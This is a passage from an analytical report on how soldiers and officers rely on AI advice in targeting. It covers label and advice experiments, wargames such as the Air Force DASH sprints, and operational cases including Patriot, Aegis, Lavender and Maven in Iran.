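| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

In the blurred videos, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, which is almost certainly chance. They still felt that the labels affected them more. The share of answers reporting some effect, good or bad, rose from 48% to 62% for correct labels and from 54% to 67% for wrong ones. The labels may really have had more influence in the blurred videos, in ways that 27 people were too few to reveal. In the blurred videos where the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, correct labels could have raised accuracy by as much as 17 percentage points, within the margin of error,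 for someone who would otherwise be right half the time.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that in the clear videos trainees were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. But their statistical model implies that trainees almost always shot a stranger with a rifle and usually shot one with a camera. The percentages are consistent with the model if 96% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right and 69% of their decisions to shoot were. On that reading, trainees shot in about 68% of the clear videos and 72% of the blurred ones, although only half showed a weapon. They were too quick to shoot, and correct labels could have prevented many of their errors.

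Trainees still had good reason to give the labels little weight, since half the labels were wrong, which is no better than chance. Many said they stopped trusting them after noticing the first mistake. For future work, the researchers suggest labels that are right 80% of the time, which would give trainees useful information that they would lose by ignoring them.

### Why advice matters more in some decisions

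Part of the difference between these experiments is arithmetic. Suppose advice to attack multiplies a person's odds of attacking by 2.2, and advice against it divides them by 2.2.

| Chance of attacking without advice | With advice to attack | With advice to hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 95% | 98% | 90% |

The advice is equally strong in both rows, but it shifts an undecided person's choice by 19 percentage points and a nearly certain person's by three to five. In the easy radar trials, cadets made the expected choice at least 99% of the time, which left almost no room for an effect. Finding influence only in morally difficult trials therefore does not show that people ignore advice in easy ones.

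The trainees' confidence is a better explanation than arithmetic for the results from the Australian videos with the camera, where they were usually wrong and had plenty of room to improve. After each video, most said they had made the right decision, even when they had not, and they were more confident with the blurred videos than with the clear ones. People may resist advice when they feel sure of what they have seen, whether or not they are right. The American civilians in Holbrook and colleagues' study also changed their answers more often when they had been unsure.

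Those civilians usually deferred to their robot, although it was as unreliable as the Australian labels. They could not look at the picture again to catch its mistakes, whereas the Australians had about 20 seconds to compare the label with the video. This chance to catch errors is a plausible reason why the two groups responded differently, though the Australians were also soldiers in training and the tasks differed in many other ways.

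Moral advice is even harder to check. A cadet cannot settle how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' by looking at the screen again. He may never find out whether the adviser was right, or agree with others on what being right would mean. He can still compare the advice with his own principles or with the law, as many of the American cadets did. But a cadet who starts with two conflicting principles can find support for either recommendation, which may be why so many others changed their choices twice.

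The obviously wrong advice in the preprint is the main exception to this pattern. Participants followed the AI's advice more often than they would have made the same choice alone, even though they had evidence against it. The error was obvious to the researchers, but participants may have found it harder to spot because they had to weigh several written risks at once, while the Australian participants only had to look at what a stranger was holding.

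An officer using a targeting system like Maven can check some things more easily than others. She can compare the yellow box around a vehicle with the video underneath it. If the software also estimates how many civilians are in the next building, she has much less to check that estimate against, and nothing on the screen can show her how many civilian deaths the target would justify.

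## What happens when officers use AI in wargames and planning exercises?

The cadets at West Point and the Royal Military Academy decided alone. On a real staff, one officer may read the software's output, another turn it into a plan and a third defend the plan to a commander. Several people then have a chance to catch a bad recommendation, but it may also seem more authoritative as it passes between them. Wargames put people into such teams, usually against an opponent, and make them deal with the consequences of earlier events.

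Wargames have small samples and give researchers less control than surveys do. Members of a team persuade one another, so a team of five counts as one observation. If the opponent reacts freely, two teams with the same briefing may soon face different problems, and a researcher can't tell whether the AI or the opponent caused them to act differently. Scripting the opponent's moves solves this problem, but then the opponent can't react to what the teams do.

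Many wargames about AI are of little use for studying trust in its advice. In Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues' *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), RAND researchers changed the rules of a commercial tabletop game to see how autonomous and AI-aided vehicles would perform, so the rules determined how well the AI worked. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues' *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND report from earlier that year, dealt with deterrence. It recommended more wargames at the operational and strategic levels, along with studies of whether new systems make escalation more likely. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 for players with at least ten years of national security experience. The designers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's AI, not the advice players received from their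 own.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) noted in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* that relatively little research had explored whether and how AI affects military decisions. A game that Stanford researchers published in 2024 is more relevant to trust.

### A crisis near Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Some had served in the military, while others came from government, intelligence agencies or universities. The experts played senior officials, such as the deputy secretary of defense, who had to advise the president.

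In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group, whose existing defenses are too slow to handle every threat. The group's commander asks to use a new AI system that tells friend from foe and decides which targets the ships should shoot first. The system can fire by itself or leave that decision to a person. According to the briefing, full autonomy would make the system 25–30% more effective in combat.

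Each team recommended rules for using the weapons. A team could let the AI choose targets and fire, let the AI choose targets but have a person decide whether to fire, or leave both decisions to people. The second option is closest to a decision support system. Teams could also restrict when the ships fired.

Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied two facts about the system. Teams read that its threat assessments were either 70–85% or 95–99% accurate in tests. They also read either that the crew had only basic training, with hands-on practice for some, or that it was well trained on a system tested in conditions much like the current ones. Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the human teams recommended.

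This is surprising because the less accurate system gets 15 to 30 of every 100 assessments wrong, while the more accurate one gets only 1 to 5 wrong. The war-college officers in Lushenko's survey trusted the most precise systems more, and Kahn and colleagues found that cadets listened more to advisers labeled "well-tested".

The simplest explanation is that there were too few teams. If the software split them evenly, about 24 teams read each description of the system's accuracy. If half the teams chose an option, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about 28 percentage points. Even if high accuracy had persuaded an extra quarter of the teams to let the AI choose targets, the effect could easily have gone undetected. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 380 teams, or roughly 1,700 experts.

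However, the game could detect some effects, because teams in its second half responded differently depending on China's behavior. In one version, China claimed control of the sea and airspace around Taiwan, and in the other it called for calm and pulled its boats back from the carrier group. China's behavior probably mattered more to the teams than the AI system's accuracy did, although the two halves of the game offered different choices, which makes them harder to compare.

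Another explanation is that neither version of the system was accurate enough. The game's second half mentions "hundreds of incidents" in three days. If the system assessed 200 of them independently, this is how many mistakes it should make:

| Accuracy | Expected mistakes in 200 incidents | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | Almost 100% |
| 85% | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 10 | Almost 100% |
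| 99% | 2 | 87% |

Not every mistake would make the system fire, but a single mistake could start a war. The president had told the teams to avoid escalation, so a team could reasonably keep people in control in every row of the table. This would look like resistance on principle, even though the team would give control to a sufficiently accurate system.

Accuracy may also have been harder to notice in the wargame than in a survey. The officers in Lushenko's survey read a short profile in which precision was one of nine features. The players in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame read about weeks of rising tension, the forces available, the president's priorities and a new weapon, then argued about it all. A real staff also has to pick out the important number from a long briefing, so accuracy's weaker effect in the wargame may be more realistic.

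In the second half, every team learned that the president had used the system regardless of their advice and that one of its ships had killed Chinese fishermen. This kept the games comparable, but the teams weren't dealing with the results of their own advice. They then chose only how to respond to China. Asking them again how much control to give the system would have shown whether its failure changed their trust.

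To get around the small sample, researchers could have language models play the officers. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, running 80 simulated games for each set-up. With GPT-3.5, the crew's training affected the simulated teams' choices, an effect that the human teams didn't show. Describing all the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference with any of the models. Newer models may imitate people better, but simulated teams can't establish what makes officers trust AI unless researchers first show that the teams react to the same things as real officers.

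### The Air Force's planning sprints

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has held a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Over two weeks, software developers build AI tools for one part of battle planning. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, test the tools in simulated missions. Participants have included captains, lieutenants, and enlisted personnel.

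Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's statement that the first sprint's tools made a command staff's decisions seven times faster. In the second sprint, in July 2025, six companies and a military team wrote software to match weapons to targets. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, when an order arrived, the software gave the battle manager a ranked list of available weapons and often explained the ranking. The choice could involve several aircraft, a data link and weapons from other services, such as Navy destroyers.

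Officials' figures for this sprint differ widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options and the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, which would make the software 120 times faster. The two men may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task, but either way their figures are better treated as rough impressions than as measurements.

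Ohlund and Claude agree more closely on the quality of the software's recommendations. Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did, and that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. A single correction to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. Claude said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target.

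The task in the third sprint, in autumn 2025, was to produce complete courses of action, such as a plan for an air strike or for moving aircraft from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard.

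Ohlund gave several reasons to be cautious about this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately stressed the participants and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and many forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and rewritten the briefing so that its software could use them.

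The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. Some tools will do better than others by luck, so the winner's score probably overstates how well it would do next time. Henley also doesn't say how many plans there were, which greatly affects the uncertainty. If people produced only 25 plans, the margin of error for the 48% would be about 20 percentage points. Even so, luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points. The result is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat people under stress on unfamiliar problems, but weak evidence about how it would compare with experienced staffs doing their usual work.

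Later events have produced fewer figures. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a larger version in May 2026 that added Space Force personnel and linked three kinds of tool. Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled the previous successes. One captain said that his team had needed up to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. The week of practice probably accounts for some of the improvement. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers the July 2026 sprint, quotes a researcher who says that the data support the operators' conclusions, but it gives no figures.

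| Event | What the software did | Usable proposals from software | Usable proposals from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | About 70% for one company | Error rate similar to the software's |
| Autumn 2025 | Proposed courses of action | 97% for the best tool | 48% |
| May 2026 | Identified objects, matched weapons and proposed courses of action | No figure | No figure |
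| July 2026 | Recommended actions against targets and proposed courses of action | No figure | No figure |

### Did battle managers accept bad plans?

These percentages describe the plans that people or machines produced. They don't measure reliance, which depends on what people did with the machine's plans. A battle manager with the best tool could have approved all its bad plans or none of them, and the tool would still have scored 97%.

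In its accounts of the second, third and July 2026 sprints, the Air Force doesn't report how often participants accepted an unusable plan. The raw data may exist. During the second sprint, a military research unit collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The final demonstrations also compared people working alone with people using the software.

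Publishing two figures for each tool would help show how well battle managers catch bad proposals: the share of all its proposals that were valid, and the share of accepted proposals that were valid. Suppose a tool makes 100 proposals, of which 70 are valid. If battle managers accept 63 valid proposals and 7 invalid ones, 90% of what they accept is valid, and they have rejected 23 of the 30 invalid proposals. If they approve proposals without checking, only about 70% of what they accept will be valid.

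The more accurate an AI tool is, the harder it is to measure how often people catch its bad plans. To estimate that rate to within ten percentage points, researchers would need to see people handle roughly 100 bad plans. A tool that is right 97% of the time would have to produce more than 3,000 plans to include that many bad ones. Researchers could instead plant bad plans among the good ones, much as Kahn and colleagues gave cadets wrong advice about aircraft.

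Operators noticed some errors. Captain Steven Mohan, who took part in the second sprint, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message. But he could report only the errors that someone caught. The developers often sat beside the battle managers and asked them for criticism, which would have encouraged the managers to look for faults. An officer using finished software in a headquarters would have less reason to look for them.

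Henley writes that trust in AI "steadily increased" during the third sprint, but reports no trust scores. The main evidence is comments from one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who arrived skeptical. She described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation, and said that this had increased her trust. Treating the plans as drafts is a sensible way to use such software. However, an Air Force public affairs office published her comments, and it would have had little reason to feature a participant who remained skeptical.

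More trust is an improvement only if the software is good enough to justify it. The sprints would be a good place to test this, because several teams' tools addressed the same kind of problem and some presumably worked much better than others. If participants' trust was well calibrated, they should have trusted the best tool most and grown warier of the weakest. If their trust in every tool rose by about the same amount, they may have been responding to speed and a convenient interface. Nguyen praised the tools as "user-friendly and timesaving", but a tool that produces bad plans could also have those qualities.

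Some military users trust AI too little. The War Zone describes tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched his off before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. Whether he was wrong depends on what the assistant would have done.

### Help where people know least

Ohlund says humans will still make the final decisions, but that helps only if they can recognize a bad plan. The participants in the third sprint produced usable plans less than half the time. Spotting a flaw in someone else's plan may be easier than writing a good one, particularly without the same time pressure, but a person who doesn't know how a jammer works is unlikely to notice that the software has used it badly.

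This problem arises partly because the tools are meant to suggest options that users would not think of, and users may be least qualified to check those options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He valued software that suggested such options, and he said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

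For this reason, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network program, has argued for keeping AI's tasks narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he says that people can second-guess AI in restricted uses because they still have a good idea of what the results should look like. The sprints partly follow this advice, since each tool does a small part of the planning. But they give people unfamiliar problems across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, where their intuition is weaker.

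Linking tools together makes checking even harder. In the May 2026 event, one company's software identified objects, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's combined the results into courses of action. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A battle manager who sees only the finished plan could find it sensible and never learn that the first tool had mistaken a fishing boat for a missile boat. To catch such errors, she would need to check the output of each step, which would use up some of the time the software had saved.

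Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, during the third sprint. That is encouraging because, as he pointed out, language models may not be trained on military jargon and acronyms. However, the best tool still produced some unusable plans. A plan that uses only real aircraft and weapons can still fail because the aircraft will run out of fuel, and that mistake is harder to spot than an invented missile.

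### Options that never reach the officer

In the second sprint, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem. In practice, people will look only at the top few, so the ranking largely determines what they can choose.

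*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) treats the triage trap as a different danger from automation bias. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that an officer with automation bias sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the others, and the officer merely approves what is left. More skepticism won't help much if the officer doesn't know what is missing. Talbert wants doctrine to require software to show rival explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even when this takes more time.

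An officer who approves the only target on her screen has not ignored any available evidence, so she has not shown automation bias in the strict sense. An experiment like Kahn and colleagues' would not detect this problem either, because participants could always see the aircraft and choose either answer.

Talbert's example from a training exercise is less clear-cut. His team, playing the enemy, used AI to monitor a hotel's surveillance cameras. A man from the other side left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. The software failed to recognize him and moved that camera's footage down its list. When another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognized his uneven walk. An analyst who had relied on the software despite the other sensor would have missed the available footage, which would have been an error of omission. This analyst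 checked, but this is one anecdote, and exercises in which nobody checked would be less likely to produce one.

Talbert also suggests hiding the software's confidence score until an analyst has recorded an initial judgment, and asking whoever authorizes a strike to explain in one sentence why the target qualifies. He admits that people under pressure may find ways around such rules or follow them mechanically. He offers no data on whether the rules work, but a wargame could test them by having some staffs follow them and others not.

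A wargame could also test the triage trap. Researchers could give several staffs the same problem and software, but have the software list the best plan first for some staffs, twentieth for others, and not at all for the rest. If staffs usually found the plan only when it was at the top, the people who designed the ranking would have more influence on the decision than the officers who approved it.

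## Does conduct in real operations match the studies?

Real operations are a rough check on the experiments, because investigators mostly study the cases that went wrong. An accident investigation can show that a crew followed or ignored a machine, but not how often crews do so. However, operations include things the experiments left out, such as orders, danger and months of practice with the same software.

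### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare the two because their settings are very similar. At the most manual setting, a person decides whether each radar track is friendly or hostile. At the next levels of automation, the system first takes over identifying tracks, then also ranks the threats for a person to engage, and finally fires by itself unless someone stops it. The technology is therefore unlikely to explain any difference in how crews relied on the two systems.

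The Army's 2002 guidance for the Patriot missile system made automatic firing the default, because a crew has very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training emphasized "rote drills" over judgment. The Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

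Because aircraft far outnumbered missiles, trusting the Patriot system was riskier than it looked. Brookings cites figures from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed the Patriot's performance. The first 30 days of fighting saw nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have countered, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had recognized all nine missiles but mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, almost a third of its total. With one mistake in 1,000 sorties, 41 of its 50 alarms, or 82%, would have been false.

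Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so these figures are only illustrative. But a crew whose drills consisted mostly of real threats would have learned to trust alarms more than was warranted in Iraq, even if the software worked as it had in training. According to Breaking Defense, two of the 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft.

Changing the settings did not solve the problem. A crew shot down the F/A-18 after the Army had introduced measures to put humans firmly in control. Kahn and colleagues report that in some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

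This is probably the closest a well-documented operation comes to the automation bias researchers test for. But the Defense Science Board also blamed the Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures. If a crew saw nothing on the screen that gave them reason to doubt an identification, confirming it was a mistake but not automation bias in the strict sense.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several trained sailors help identify each track on an Aegis ship, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* still shot down a civilian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* a year earlier. The crew reported a military aircraft descending toward them, although the Aegis data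 showed a civilian one climbing. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, but according to the more cautious 2024 brief, the crew did not seem to recognize the information. If the crew misread the display, the accident is better evidence about stress than about distrust, because greater trust in Aegis would not have helped a sailor who thought it was showing a descending fighter.

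Some of the evidence for the Navy's skepticism also dates from after the disaster. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that signals an aircraft to identify itself may not be working. If time is short and no correct reply arrives, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This shows that a crew can distrust its equipment without becoming slower to fire, though it cannot show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier.

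The Navy teaches skepticism of some machines but not all. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. A survey that asked naval officers how much they trust automation in general would miss this difference between tasks.

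### Lavender: hasty checks or permissive orders?

Israel's Lavender system scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to *The Jerusalem Post*, which summarized a *Washington Post* investigation, being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phone numbers often could raise a person's score.

The dispute over how officers used Lavender began with +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an article based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Longreads (2024) summarizes its main claims. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check the raw intelligence or the system's reasons for choosing someone. One source typically spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

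Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. Checking that each target is male removes only the women, so most of the 100 errors would probably remain. Checking the whole list takes less than six hours at 20 seconds per target, but 500 hours at half an hour per target. An officer who has to clear the list in a day can't do the longer check, whether or not she trusts the software.

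Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects these claims. In an account updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and says that being listed there is never enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts of +972's unnamed sources.

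The two accounts differ partly because the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. The rules can require an independent examination even if an officer spends only 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible, and asks what analysis follows the machine's initial screening. Records of how long officers took and how many names they rejected could help answer this, but the military has not given outsiders access to its systems, according to IEMed (2025).

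Another explanation is that commanders made the main decision. In a footnote to the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They cite reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post*. But the *Post*'s investigation also found that senior Israeli officers debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny, so it does not rule out hasty checks.

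Commanders can change the number of errors by moving the software's cut-off score, even if officers check each name exactly as before. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90, 50 of them wrongly marked, and another 2,000 score between 70 and 90, 400 of them wrongly marked. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 triples the list and raises the error rate from 5% to 15%.

Rules on civilian harm may matter even more. Common Dreams reports +972's claim that the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths when targeting a junior operative and more than 100 when targeting a senior one. The army says it assesses each strike individually.

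If 1,000 strikes each killed five bystanders, and 100 of the strikes were aimed at the wrong person, they would kill 5,100 people who were not legitimate targets. Perfect checking would cancel those 100 strikes and save 600 people, about 12% of the total. The other 4,500 would die in strikes on correctly identified targets, so eliminating automation bias would not prevent most of the deaths.

An officer's quick approval of a target is weak evidence of what she believes about Lavender. She may trust the system too much, or she may doubt it but approve the target because her commander has already accepted a 10% error rate. Neither explanation excuses the officers who did the checking.

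### What is known about Maven in Iran

The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, or about 340 a day, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike order. If each review took one person an hour, the work would have required about 43 people on eight-hour shifts every day.

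Planners had prepared some of the targets years earlier, which would have reduced the workload. But according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, they also added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Once the fighting began, Maven could process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

Earlier evidence suggested that Maven's output was worth checking. Air Force Times cites 2024 data in which Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software may have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy in 2026.

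Relying on AI quickly can also be sensible. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, cites a general who said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who turns away from a missile that isn't there usually loses little, whereas a strike on the wrong building can't be undone.

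The best-known failure was a strike on an elementary school in Minab on the war's first day. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian officials put it at more than 175. The building had once been part of a neighboring naval base. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes a report that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the military's systems did not share information.

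Reports differ on AI's role in the deadly school strike in Iran. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people working with old information. Klare says AI's role is unclear. He reports that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also that officials told the *New York Times* new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. According to O'Connor, other media reports cite over-reliance on AI.

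If reviewers saw only the old record, they would probably have approved the target whether software or a colleague had proposed it, so their error would not be automation bias in the strict sense. The evidence against the target was in the analyst's note, in recent satellite photographs and on the school's own website, and a reviewer with more time might have found it. A faster process can therefore produce more wrong approvals even if nobody's trust in the machine changes.

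No published inquiry has examined how officers checked Maven's output. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*) and may have asked them about this. A Pentagon official said in July that the investigation was continuing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

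Even a thorough report on Minab would cover only one strike. Estimating how often officers accepted bad recommendations would require a sample of ordinary targets, including those they rejected. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian harm team has shrunk from ten people to one. This may have made such checks harder.

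### Why aversion and rapid approval can both be true

Israeli personnel approved fewer simulated strikes when a machine recommended them, but some Israeli officers reportedly approved targets from the AI system Lavender within seconds. Even if both accounts are accurate, they don't necessarily conflict.

One possible reason is that the machine's role becomes less visible as a target moves through a headquarters. Participants in the experiment knew whether a recommendation came from AI or from human analysts. According to the Israeli military, a commander receives a target that an analyst has identified and an intelligence officer has approved. The commander may regard the target as human work and feel no aversion to it, even though software flagged it first.

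Orders can also make an officer's reluctance to rely on AI irrelevant. Participants in the experiment decided for themselves how much certainty to demand and how much civilian harm to accept, but in war commanders can set both. If the commander's standard is loose, an officer who would prefer a human analyst's recommendation may still approve nearly everything from either source, because nearly everything meets that standard.

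Rejecting a target may also have consequences in a real operation that it doesn't have in a survey. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that these systems serve mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and criticized an excessive focus on how many targets forces strike. If superiors count strikes, an officer who rejects a doubtful target makes her unit look less productive, even without a formal quota.

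Workload limits what even a skeptical officer can do. An Israeli intelligence source cited by The Conversation said it was "not feasible at all" for people to check every target AI produced in Gaza. An officer in that position has to either let some targets through unchecked, which the Israeli military's rules do not allow, or hold up the strikes, which her commander may not allow.

Finally, experiments are usually too short for people to get used to a system. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. The average cadet received AI advice on four or five pictures, and about half of it was wrong. An officer who handles 50 recommendations a day sees 1,500 in a month. If 95% are right, 1,425 of them encourage her to stop checking. The other 75 should discourage her, but only if someone tells her they were wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication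 that the military had a process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use.

These pressures are plausible causes of rapid approval, but the operations do not show how much each one contributed or what would have happened without the software. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would have tried to strike just as widely within the limits of human capacity.

Armed forces could learn more from their own records if their software logs when an officer opens a target and what she decides. If officers reject fewer targets on busy days, workload is a likely cause. If they reject fewer after months of use, with the same workload and quality of targets, they have probably stopped checking because the system is usually right.
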